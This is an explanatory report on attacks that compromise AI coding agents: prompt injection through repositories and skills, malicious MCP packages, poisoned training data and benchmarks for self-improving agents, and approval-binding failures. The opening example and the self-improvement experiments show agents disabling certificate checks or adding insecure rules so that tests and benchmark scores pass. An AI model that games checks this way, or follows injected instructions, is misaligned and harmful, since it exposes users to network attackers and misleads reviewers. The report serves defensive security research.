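When a program connects securely to a website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that shows it controls the address. Checking the certificate stops somebody on the network from posing as the site. Suppose the test for the download function uses a temporary server with a homemade certificate. The certificate check fails, so the test fails too. The agent gets the test to pass by switching off certificate checking, and adds the comment "so the tests pass". In everyday use, an attacker on the network could now replace the file that a user downloads.

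The request is real, and the tool's code passes the automated test. A colleague who reads the line may also accept it, because the comment gives a reason for removing the check. But the code does not show whether an outsider wanted the check removed.

Agents make errors like this even when there is no sign that an outsider was involved. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes an automated scan of 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. The scanner flagged five certificate-validation errors in pull requests from the coding tool Cursor that were still awaiting a decision. Al Hasan and Biswas mention a report of an agent that got past failing tests by disabling security logic. Without other evidence, the sensible conclusion is that the function is insecure code.

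It would be malicious assistance if, for example, somebody had altered the team's instruction file so that agents switch off certificate checks whenever a test fails. The evidence for that would be in the file's history, the pages the agent read and a record of its actions. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so many teams would have trouble telling whether the assistance was malicious.

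### The postmark-mcp connector

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm. It was an MCP server that let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, and it worked. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, the package became malicious in version 1.0.16, when it began sending a hidden copy of each message to an outsider.

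Koi, a security company, discovered the change, a single added line. It reports that the publisher copied the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. Postmark has confirmed that it had no part in the package and had not published its own server on npm.

The accounts differ on how long the publisher spent earning trust. Koi stresses fifteen clean versions and warns of tools that stay legitimate for months. But Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the clean versions came out within about two days. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the outsider is weak because it is based on 1,500 downloads a week and assumptions about how many copies were in use. Koi presents it as a guess.

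The package meets all three conditions. A user asked for an email to be sent, the recipient got it, and an outsider read it too. Snyk classifies the incident as a backdoor in code, not an attack on the AI through prompts or context. Both descriptions are correct. The harmful line was in a file, and Koi's scanning software flagged the new version, but the harm occurred only as part of carrying out a user's request.

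The code that Snyk published also shows why approving each message would not have helped. The assistant supplied the recipient, subject and text, and the package then added the extra address, which the assistant could not see. A user who checked those details before approving the message would have found them correct.

### The 0DIN demonstration

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a Mozilla team that studies attacks on AI systems. A developer copies an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent follows the project's setup notes, meets a routine error, and runs the command that the error message recommends. That command starts a setup script, which fetches a second command from outside the repository and runs it. In the demonstration, the second command gave the attacker control of the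 machine with the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two lines of ordinary output, ending with "Environment ready".

Hall and Engelbrecht summarize the agent's part as "It decided to fix an error." The request was real, and the message at the end is what most developers would look for. The account shows that message but not a working application, so the help was complete only if the setup also did its ordinary job, which an attacker could easily arrange. The outsider steered Claude Code through what it read, which is enough to make it a compromised tool.

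The claim that the repository contained no malicious code is more doubtful. The final command was kept elsewhere, so the attacker could change it at any time without touching the project. As eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) observes, this left scanners and reviewers with little to flag. But the repository did contain a script that would run whatever it fetched, and a reader could have objected to it for that alone. The packages in the AWS report that load a file from an attacker's server use the same trick.

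A person who followed the setup notes by hand could have been fooled too. But a developer working by hand might have opened the script, and this one had handed the whole job to the agent and saw only the result. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work, because it had no real victims and Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate.

### The older and newer threats compared

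The table compares typical cases, and an attack can belong in both columns, as postmark-mcp does. The table does not show whether the differences defeat existing checks.

| | Older threat: malicious code | Newer threat: malicious assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful object | A line, file, package or binary that does harm when it runs | A piece of help that somebody asked for; each part may look harmless |
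| Moment of harm | When somebody installs, builds or runs the software | Sometimes while the agent is still working, before any commit; sometimes later, through a weakness in the finished software |
| Trace left | Malicious code somewhere in the source, the release archive, the binary or a file that the software loads | Code, dependencies and shared settings leave a trace in the repository; commands, local settings and explanations may leave one only in logs or conversations; verdicts remain in the review record |
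| Who could notice | Reviewers, packagers, scanner operators and people who rebuild the software | The developer, by comparing the agent's actions with the request; whoever keeps and reads its logs; reviewers, if the harm reaches the code |

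## How an AI coding tool comes to be compromised

An attacker can compromise a coding tool through its code, its instructions, the material it reads or its model. These four routes differ in the access the attacker needs and in how long the compromise lasts. A sentence planted on a web page usually affects an agent for one task, while a line planted in a project's instruction file reaches the agent whenever someone uses it in that project. A flaw in a model affects everyone who uses the model.

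### The tool's own distribution

The most direct method is to change the program that developers install. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent and runs a marketplace for extensions, including one from Anthropic that adds Claude Code to the editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, a tampered copy of that extension was available there on 29 October 2026 from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected. The English notice lists version 2.1.313, and the Japanese notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312.

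The tampered extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. It then tried to switch on remote login and open a connection through which the attacker could get in. On most machines the first of these steps failed, because switching on remote login takes administrator rights. The Mac version also had a bug, which Hall (2026) describes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, an analysis published by the security company Phorion. The malware first checked whether remote login was off, which an ordinary account is not allowed to do. It treated the resulting error message as if remote login were already on, and so never tried to enable remote login. A Mac was still exposed if its owner had already turned on remote login.

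The extension was available for about eleven hours, but an infected machine could stay infected for much longer. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the attacker's key and some background scripts would remain.

This was ordinary malware and did not involve the AI model. Hall found that the attacker had put the harmful code in front of what otherwise looked like the standard extension. It ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the developer had asked for anything. A tampered colour-theme extension could have done the same damage.

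Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, attributes the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, and that Fireworks had exposed. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the key opened a store of traces, which are records of coding agents' work, and that some traces contained login credentials nobody had removed. The attacker used credentials from the traces to get further into Cursor's systems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker then placed the tampered copies directly in the cache, where the marketplace keeps copies of extensions ready to serve. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) adds that the attacker reached customer data.

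The attacker therefore needed no access to Anthropic or to the extension's source code. A publisher's signature can expose this kind of swap if the editor checks it before installing the file. The incident also shows a risk in keeping records of what agents do, because an agent that works with passwords may leave them in the records, and anyone who obtains the records can use those passwords against other systems.

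In July 2025, an attacker exploited an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the public repository of the editor extension for Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. The code included a written instruction for the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS shipped it in an official release, so checking that the extension came from AWS would not have revealed the change. AWS said that a syntax error had stopped the code from working, and it replaced the release.

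Unlike the Cursor malware, the Amazon Q attack relied on the agent to do the damage. The attacker tried to make it wipe developers' machines, which is sabotage rather than malicious assistance, because the agent would not be answering a request and the developer would soon notice.

Tampering with distribution can also produce malicious assistance. The postmark-mcp package, for example, sent users' emails and secretly copied them to an outsider. The attacker must control the package or its publisher's account, and the compromise lasts until users remove the bad version. Some users will receive that version without choosing it, because their configuration doesn't specify which version to install. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent configuration. In 260 of them, a configuration file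 named an MCP package without fixing its version. That was 9.8% of all the repositories and 24.5% of the 1,063 with any MCP configuration.

A developer who starts such a server may get new code even though nobody has changed the repository. The survey can't show how often this happens, because Kapner and colleagues read the files without running the agents. They also found many of the repositories through lists and labels that advertise agent tools, so other projects may differ.

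### Standing instructions

An attacker can compromise an AI coding tool by changing the guidance it loads rather than the program itself. The attacker needs control over an instruction file or a skill, which may reach a developer through a shared project, a template or a public marketplace. The altered text then keeps influencing the tool across sessions until somebody removes or corrects it.

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious skill could make models choose an attacker's package during ordinary programming tasks, which the paper calls dependency steering. The attacker writes the skill and registers the package, but does not alter the model or the developer's request.

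Let *M*(*S*, *q*) be the answer that model *M* gives to task *q* with skill *S* loaded, and let Deps be the set of packages that the answer imports, installs or lists as dependencies. For a set of tasks *Q* and an attacker's package *P*, the success rate is

(1/|*Q*|) Σ Pr[*P* ∈ Deps(*M*(*S*, *q*))],

where the sum runs over all the tasks in *Q*. In words, it is the average probability that the attacker's package appears among the dependencies in the answer.

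The researchers used a made-up package, `awesome_request`, whose name resembles that of `requests`, a popular Python library for fetching data from the web. In the simplest attack, the skill recommended the package openly. In the stronger attack, a language model wrote an extra passage for the skill in the style of a company security rule, and a scoring model rated how well the passage worked. The system saved successful approaches and reused them in later attempts.

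The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on tasks that a language model wrote around popular Python packages. The first column of figures shows how often the models invented any package name when the skill was harmless.

| Model | Invented a package, harmless skill | Chose the attacker's package, open recommendation | Chose the attacker's package, optimised skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 7.1% | 78.6% |
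| Phi-4-mini | 13.8% | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.6% | 66.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0% | 61.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |

The two larger Qwen models invented no packages in this test, so an attacker relying on made-up names would have gained nothing, but they were the easiest to steer with the optimised skill. Better coding ability may therefore reduce slopsquatting without protecting against a malicious skill, though five models are too few to establish a general rule. The optimised skills succeeded less often on tasks from real Stack Overflow questions, between 21% and 72% of the time.

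Qwen2.5-Coder-14B never used `requets`, a misspelling of the real library, when the skill openly recommended it, probably because the model treated the name as a typo. The optimised skill raised the rate of use to 74%.

The experiment's evidence that such skills are hard to spot is weaker. The scoring system could reward inconspicuous wording and reject any passage that named the package outright, but for the main results the researchers turned both features off and optimised only for success. In a separate test, simple disguises of the package's name made little difference to the attack's success, but the attack failed completely when the researchers removed the name or obscured it heavily. A developer who reads the skill can therefore look for unfamiliar package names and check each one.

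Automatic scanners did worse than such a reader might. Of three that search for known patterns, two found nothing and one reported a low risk. Only one of four tools that use language models or agents flagged the skills. A sandbox, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors what happens, also flagged them. The researchers then used the problems these two detectors reported to further optimise the attack for one model. The language-model or agent tool no longer reported a problem, and the sandbox changed its rating from malicious to suspicious. These changes also reduced the attack's success rate from 89.7% to 65.5%.

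All five models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, and none ran inside a commercial coding agent. The researchers examined only the models' answers and did not test whether a developer or an agent would install the package. In a real attack, the result would be malicious assistance if the package did its advertised job while serving the attacker, but if the package only stole passwords on installation, the skill would have delivered ordinary malware.

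Skills can grant permissions as well as give advice. In Claude Code, a skill can pre-approve tools for the turn in which the agent uses it, although rules that forbid an action or require asking the user first still apply. Kapner and colleagues found such broad pre-approvals in 101 of their 2,660 agent setups (3.8%) and in 19 of 511 collections of skills (3.7%). They don't assume that these were mistakes or attacks. But whoever writes such a skill influences both what the model tries to do and what the harness lets it do without asking.

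Kapner and colleagues cite an earlier study that searched 31,132 skills for patterns of vulnerability. A skill can be vulnerable because its author was careless, so we can't tell from a count of vulnerable skills how many are malicious.

### Material read during a task

An attacker who controls neither the tool nor its instructions can still publish text that the agent may read. In the 0DIN demonstration, setup notes and an error message were enough. Attackers can use public issues and pull requests in a similar way when agents process them automatically. The attacker needs very little access, but usually can't be sure which agent will read the text or when.

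The PromptMink campaign used this route to influence the choice of dependencies. Its operators wrote packages to attract coding agents. For example, an agent that needs a package to retry failed downloads may choose one based on its description, so an attacker could write a description that closely matches that request.

When an attacker writes a package to attract agents, an agent may compare real alternatives sensibly and still choose the wrong one, because the attacker supplied the information the agent used to compare them. In slopsquatting, the attacker instead waits for the agent to make a mistake.

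Roesner and Kohno point out that attacks through outside material work only while the malicious input is present, unless the attacker also gets something into the agent's memory files. A web page is often present for only one task, but a dependency stays in the project even after the agent has lost the context in which it chose it. Here too, the outcome is malicious assistance only if the package both does its advertised job and serves the attacker.

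### Poisoned training data

Language models learn to program from large collections of existing code, much of it public. An attacker who gets bad examples into a collection may teach a model to reproduce them. The attacker can also try to make the model write insecure code only in particular situations, so that it performs normally in most tests. Roesner and Kohno refer to a substantial body of research on poisoned training data, including work on coding models.

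The attacker has to influence the training data without being noticed, and can't easily predict what the model will learn from it. But if the attack works, it lasts as long as people use the model. A developer can't remove a single bad behavior from a model the way they can delete a bad skill. A successful attack can be a clear case of malicious assistance, because the model itself writes the insecure line of code as part of an otherwise useful answer.

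### Poisoning an agent that improves itself

An attacker may also be able to change an agent's behavior without changing the model. Some experimental agents rewrite parts of their own harness, such as their instructions or tools, and keep the changes that improve their score on a benchmark, a set of tasks scored by tests. Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker who controlled only the benchmark could make such an agent write insecure code for later users. The idea follows Thompson's compiler, which copied its hidden additions into each new version of itself.

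They tested three published systems. Each attempts the benchmark, uses a record of its attempts to propose an improvement to itself, makes the change and tries again. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own code and can write new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) mainly changed its coding instructions in these experiments. Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, can rewrite its instructions for doing tasks and for improving itself.

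The main benchmark involved the same flaw as the download function that skips certificate checking. Five tasks asked for code to fetch something over a secure connection. The test servers used self-signed certificates, so code could pass only by turning off the certificate check. The tests did not explicitly reward insecure code, and turning off the check can be reasonable on a private test server. A matching clean benchmark used valid certificates.

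After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave them ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public addresses, and the agents had no reason to turn off certificate checking.

#### Results for certificate checking

In two SICA runs with Qwen3.5-397B and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 30 solutions turned off the check. Both Hyperagents runs with Sonnet 4.5 had the same result. In the comparison runs with the clean benchmark, the evolved agents wrote no solutions with this flaw.

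In SICA, three AI reviewers with different instructions examined every proposed change and might have stopped the attack. In the Qwen runs, all three supported turning off the check everywhere because doing so improved the score. In the Sonnet run, the component that proposed improvements called its own rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested making it conditional, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the rule stayed unconditional.

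The DGM was harder to attack. Its original instructions are to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed its internal prompt. They removed two passages that favoured general improvements and one against creating tools for parsing error messages, and they added encouragement to build tools that generate reusable code. They call the change substantial and say their imagined attacker could not have made it. Their result is evidence only about this less cautious version of the DGM.

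Even with the change, the attack's success depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent built a tool that wrote insecure code, and all 30 solutions were insecure in both runs. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent built a tool that was unsafe by default in one of two runs, but it never used the tool and wrote only safe solutions. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent built tools that kept the certificate check on by default, and its solutions were safe. Sonnet 4.5 was not similarly resistant in SICA or Hyperagents, so a stronger model alone is not a reliable defence.

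The contaminated agents also produced insecure solutions on tasks quite unlike the benchmark, in which a secure connection was incidental, such as fetching a user's picture or checking for an update. Each agent attempted five such tasks three times. When the task description mentioned a secure connection, 13 to 15 of each agent's 15 solutions were insecure, compared with 10 to 15 when only the web address indicated one.

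#### The weaker backdoor result

The attack was much less effective at getting agents to add a deliberate backdoor. In this benchmark, agents wrote code that should return a single record, and the attacker wanted them to add a hidden option that returned all the records. When the tests did not require that option, none of the solutions to the new tasks contained it. When the tests did require it, at most 12 of 30 solutions contained it, in one run of the modified DGM with Qwen3.5-397B. Most of the other 18 were too broken to run, so they aren't evidence that the agent avoided the backdoor for safety reasons. A second run produced no backdoored solutions, and neither SICA nor Hyperagents learned to add the backdoor.

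Roesner and Kohno suggest that the models treated the backdoor as a peculiarity of the benchmark. Turning off certificate checking, by contrast, takes a few familiar lines of code that programmers sometimes have a good reason to write, and it causes no visible fault when the certificate is valid. The attack seems to work better with flaws that look like ordinary programming, which reviewers may also be inclined to excuse.

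The researchers used these lessons to design two more benchmarks. One taught agents to skip the signature check on a token, a small piece of signed data that can prove who a user is. The contaminated agents skipped the check in 43 of 48 solutions with the modified DGM, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA. The other benchmark encouraged unsafe ways of loading configuration files. It succeeded fully on the modified DGM, while the other two systems often used a less dangerous but still risky method.

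#### Persistence

The researchers tested whether the habit would disappear by letting one contaminated agent from each system continue improving on different benchmarks. This changed each agent's instructions or tools but did not retrain its model. The table shows how many of 30 solutions turned off certificate checking.

| System and model | After more of the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark | After a general security benchmark | After a benchmark designed to remove this flaw |
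|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | 29 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark barely changed the agent's behavior because insecure code passed it. The general security benchmark included a certificate task that the researchers had added, but its wording often didn't trigger the bad habit, so the agent could pass the task and still write insecure code elsewhere.

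Only the benchmark that penalised this particular flaw had much effect, and its designers already knew about the flaw. Even with that benchmark, the modified DGM kept its insecure tool and sometimes used it. SICA replaced its unconditional rule with a conditional one. Only Hyperagents removed the harmful instruction completely.

Roesner and Kohno also added a security reviewer to SICA. In the first round, the reviewer approved the harmful change because it applied to a test environment, and half the solutions to new tasks were insecure. In the next round, the reviewer required the agent to try a proper certificate check first, and all the solutions were safe. A reviewer that could reject a change regardless of the benchmark score might do better.

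The result closely fits the definition of malicious assistance. A user gets the working function they asked for, but an attacker on the network can interfere with it. The compromise can last for many versions after the poisoned benchmark is gone. It is less hidden than Thompson's, though, because the harmful instructions and tools remain in files that people can read, and ordinary code analysis could easily find this flaw.

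The three agents are research systems, and Roesner and Kohno know of no production code that came from them. They tested each agent in only a few runs, and the attacker had to persuade someone to use the poisoned benchmark. However, commercial tools are moving in a related direction. Claude Code, for example, now writes much of the code for its own later versions, although people review it.

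## Whether the action approved is the action carried out

A developer answers a permission prompt before the action happens. Binding is the link between an approval and the exact content or action it covers. If binding is weak, a compromised tool or a malicious repository can use a permission given for something else. This can happen even when the developer reads the prompt carefully, so it is a different problem from inattentive approval.

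The prompt for running a project's tests, for example, shows a description and the command `npm test`. That command runs a script in the project, which may read files, contact a server or start other programs. The text the developer saw, the command the harness recorded and the command's effects can therefore differ. The description may leave out part of the command, and the command may do more than its name suggests.

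### A definition of binding failure

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gives a formal account of these mismatches in coding agents. The obvious approach would be to compare the approved action with the one carried out, but an allow rule has no single approved action. A developer who allows every command that begins with `npm run test` has approved a pattern before any particular command exists. Wang therefore compares a grant, *G*, with a later call, *c*:

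*G* = (principal, agent, session, tool, scope)

*c* = (agent, session, tool, arguments)

The grant records the person who gave permission (the principal), the agent and session present at the time, the tool covered, and the scope of the permission, which is an exact command or a pattern. The call is what an agent later asks the harness to do. It is admissible if it falls within that scope and comes from the same agent and session as the grant, or from another that the configuration explicitly extends the grant to.

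Two more terms describe what the call does. The environment, σ, is the state of the machine and the project when the call runs, including any scripts that start automatically. E(*c*, σ) is the set of effects that the call produces in that environment, and Perm_G(*c*) is the set of effects that the wording of the grant permits. Binding fails if the harness carries out *c* without asking again and either

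*c* is not admissible under *G*, or E(*c*, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(*c*).

The action carried out can differ from the one approved either because the grant doesn't cover the call, or because the grant covers it but the call has effects beyond those permitted. A program can check whether the grant covers the call by comparing recorded values. Checking effects is harder, because the same call can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another.

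Wang also has to decide, separately for each test, which effects a grant permits. Permission to run a project's tests, for example, covers reading the usual test files but not a file that Wang planted elsewhere. Wang didn't ask developers what they believed they were approving, so the results measure departures from Wang's own policy, which is a natural reading of most but not all of the permissions.

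### Six classes of failure

Wang divided the failures into six classes and tested each with Claude Code. The tool class has two rows because Wang tried two kinds of substitution.

| Class | What goes wrong | What Wang tested | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A command fits the allowed pattern but reaches something the pattern doesn't suggest | An allowed test command starts a script that reads another file | 20 of 20 |
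| Argument | A command has wider effects than its exact wording describes | An approved commit includes an extra file | 9 of 20 |
| Temporal | A permission from one session takes effect in a later one | A saved rule lets a command run in a new session | 20 of 20 |
| Tool | A different tool does the work | The agent has permission for a web-reading tool but tries to reach the network through the shell | 0 of 19 |
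| Tool | A different program runs under the approved program's name | A substitute for a file-reading program also writes to a file | 20 of 20 |
| Delegation | A second agent uses a permission given to the first | A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, runs a script approved for the main agent | 18 of 19 |
| Semantic | The prompt doesn't faithfully describe the command | The description omits the name of the file that the command touches | 2 of 20 |

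These rates are not a ranking of risks. The temporal result largely follows from how allow rules work, and a developer who chose not to be asked again may have wanted that. It counts as a failure only because Wang's policy limits a permission to the session in which the developer gave it. The semantic result comes from an automatic search for a file name, and a description can name the right file but still mislead a reader about what will happen to it.

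In the second, more worrying tool test, the agent had permission to use `cat`, which displays a file's contents, but Wang had set up the machine to run a different program under that name. The harness allowed it to run because the name was approved. In one run the model declined to write to a file, reasoning that it had permission only to read, but the substitute program had already written to it.

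### A commit with an extra file

Wang's commit test shows how a command can match its approval word for word and still do something the developer didn't intend. The developer approves `git commit -m "wip"`, which records changes with the message "wip" (work in progress). Git normally includes only the changes that somebody has selected. But this project has a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, which selects every changed file, including one that contains the developer's scratch notes. When the agent runs the approved command, the commit therefore includes the notes.

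The call is admissible because it is exactly the command in the grant. The hook, which is part of σ, puts the notes into E(*c*, σ), but they are not in Perm_G(*c*) because nothing in the approved command refers to them. The model has behaved reasonably, and there is no attacker. If the developer then pushes the commit to the team's shared repository, colleagues can read the notes, and if the project is public, so can everyone else.

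This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66%). In ten other runs, the agent tried a more specific command that named only the source file it had been working on, and the harness rejected it because it did not match the approved text. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit. Every commit that went through included the notes, so the 45% mostly reflects how the agent worded its command.

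This commit was arguably authorised if the developer wrote the hook so that commits would add every changed file, but not if the developer had just copied somebody else's project and approved the same command without knowing about the hook.

Wang's figures come from one version of Claude Code with one model, in environments built to produce these failures, so they don't measure how often approved commands go wrong in real projects. Claude Code also loaded a summary of an earlier session into each of the 138 valid runs in the main study. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the confidence intervals may be too narrow. Wang tried to repeat the work with OpenAI's Codex CLI, but found no approval step for individual actions when Codex ran without a user present.

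None of the tests involved an attacker or prompt injection. An attacker who writes a repository can choose its scripts, links and settings, and so controls much of σ. Security researchers demonstrated several such attacks on commercial tools in 2026.

### SymJack

*SymJack*, which the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, describes an attack that exploits the assumption that a command's text shows where the command will write. The attack relies on a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that points to another location. When a program writes to the link, the operating system normally writes to that other location.

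In the demonstration, a malicious repository's instruction file leads the agent to propose copying what looks like a video into a documentation folder. The destination is actually a link to the agent's own configuration. Once the developer approves the copy, it changes the configuration, and the attacker's program starts when the developer next restarts the agent. The harness runs exactly the command shown on the screen. As in the commit example, the environment gives the command an effect that its wording doesn't reveal, but here an attacker set up that environment.

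The attack worked on coding agents from six companies. Google declined to treat it as a vulnerability because the user had explicitly approved the action, and OpenAI gave much the same reason. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links. GitHub and xAI had not replied when Adversa AI last updated its account on 27 May.

Google and OpenAI are right that the victim must first open a malicious repository and then give approval. But the victim approved a copy into a documentation folder, which does not seem to amount to consent to a change in the agent's configuration.

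Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope but later changed Claude Code's prompt. Adversa AI says the new prompt removes the deception by showing the real destination. In its own comparison of the two versions, however, the new warning for the project's file of MCP servers still showed the link's path rather than its target's. For a private login key outside the project, the sensitive folder appeared only in the option to allow access permanently, so a user who chose the ordinary "Yes" could easily miss it.

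In July, the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a related problem with links in six coding assistants. According to OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026), some vendors had fixed it.

### TrustFall

When a developer first opens a folder in Claude Code, it displays the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published earlier in May, disputes that answering yes is also informed consent to run the programs the folder defines. Whoever writes a repository can define MCP servers in it and use its settings to approve them in advance. Once the developer accepted the folder, Claude Code started those servers as ordinary programs with the developer's full rights, without the model having to request anything.

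Adversa AI found the same behaviour in the terminal versions of Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Gemini's prompt listed the servers by name, Cursor's mentioned MCP in general terms and Copilot's didn't mention it. Claude Code's prompt had once included a warning about the servers and an option to trust the folder without them, but Anthropic had removed both. Claude Code skipped the prompt when it ran on an automated build machine with no user present.

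Anthropic told the researchers that this was the intended design. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, the company held that a user who trusts a folder has consented to the use of everything in it. In Wang's terms, Anthropic reads Perm_G very broadly, and on that reading there is no binding failure. But many users would probably read the permission more narrowly, because the on-screen question is about the project's origin and doesn't mention starting programs.

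Anthropic's documentation has since described a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some sessions skip it. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* tested later versions, Claude Code 2.1.185 and Codex CLI 0.143.0, and found that code from a repository could still run after the user had trusted the folder and before the first prompt. Codex asked for a second decision before running a hook, but it started a local MCP server without one.

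Trust in a folder can also outlast the files that were in it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that coding agents ask about a folder only once, even though its configuration files can start programs or widen the agent's permissions. If someone changes those files afterwards, the old answer may still apply. This is a stronger example of the temporal problem than Wang's test, because what the developer approved has changed, and not just the session. (A deployment approval can go out of date in the same way if files change behind it.)

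### Plugin4Shell

In the Plugin4Shell case, the approval came from a marketplace for plugins, which are add-ons for coding agents. A marketplace can pin a reviewed plugin to a Git commit, whose identifier depends on the exact contents, to stop the publisher from swapping in a malicious version. This should tie the approval very strongly to the reviewed code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it.

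Git lets people give a branch almost any name, including one that looks like a commit identifier. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The tools requested the reviewed code but didn't check that they had received it. The user didn't have to approve anything at the time, so more care would not have protected them.

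Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their tools. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* warns that marketplaces can't solve the problem themselves, so users have to update their agents. The fix is simple. The pin already identifies the right contents, so the agent only has to compare its download with the pin and stop if they differ.

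### Binding an approval to an agent and a session

Wang's proposed defence, the approval token, applies a similar comparison to actions. It uses a keyed hash, a short code that a program computes from some data and a secret key. Anyone who changes the data without having the key can't compute the matching code. The token is

H_k(principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope, expiry),

where H_k is the keyed hash with secret key *k*. A program outside the model creates the token for a grant and stores it. Before each later call, a checking program computes the code again from that call's details and looks for a match. If there isn't one, it blocks the call. For a rule that allows a pattern, the arguments field holds the pattern, because nobody knows the exact command in advance.

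Wang tested the token by passing the recorded calls from 118 earlier runs through the checking program. Delegation failures fell from 18 of 19 runs to none, because the subagent's identity didn't match the one in the token. Temporal failures fell from 20 of 20 to none. The token also blocked all six attempts in new live sessions, three for each class. For the temporal tests, though, Wang gave the token a made-up earlier session. These tests show that the token rejects a mismatch, but they don't reproduce a real approval carrying over from one day to the next.

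The token may also prevent legitimate work. None of the six live sessions completed its task after the token blocked the call. Developers often want a subagent to use the main agent's permissions, and Wang did not test whether the token could allow a proper handover while blocking an unapproved one.

With the token, scope failures stayed at 20 of 20 and argument failures fell only from 9 to 8. The one commit it stopped had a second, harmless command attached, which Claude Code's own matching had accepted. In the other eight, the agent, session, tool and command were all correct, so the token matched and the hook added the notes as before. The same happened in a live run with the token in force.

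More precise matching can't solve this, because the command never changed. Checking whether the environment has changed since the approval wouldn't help in these tests either, because the hook was already there. Someone would have to work out what the hook will do before approving the command, which Wang leaves as an open problem. The prototype also kept the secret key in a file that the agent's account could read, so an agent that found the file might be able to make its own tokens.

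### Binding the call to what the approver sees

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) proposes a system that also controls what the approver sees. The paper compares it to European rules for online payments, which tie a payment code to the amount and payee shown to the customer. If either changes, the code no longer works.

Their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and the resources it wants to use. An approval works as follows:

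1. The agent sends the gateway a proposed call. The gateway converts it to a standard form that lists the tool, all the arguments and every recipient or other target, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of that form.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from the standard form and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a code that includes the digest.
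4. The gateway carries out the call it stored. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

In simulated attacks that changed a call's arguments after approval, the attacker succeeded every time when the approval did not name the call, and never against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building or running agents, and could measure whether a call could be changed after approval in eight approval mechanisms. Three resisted such changes, one resisted them partly, and four allowed them. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

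The faithful card matters when the agent misdescribes a call before anyone approves it. In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which omitted the extra recipient, and all refused when they saw the card. Across 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card.

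The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals happened because the cards in the experiment contained placeholder text where a real message would have been. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. No people took part, so the results are better evidence about automated approval than about what a developer would notice. In almost every test, a card on the agent's own machine worked as well as one on a phone. But no test gave the attacker control of that machine's display, which is when a separate phone should help.

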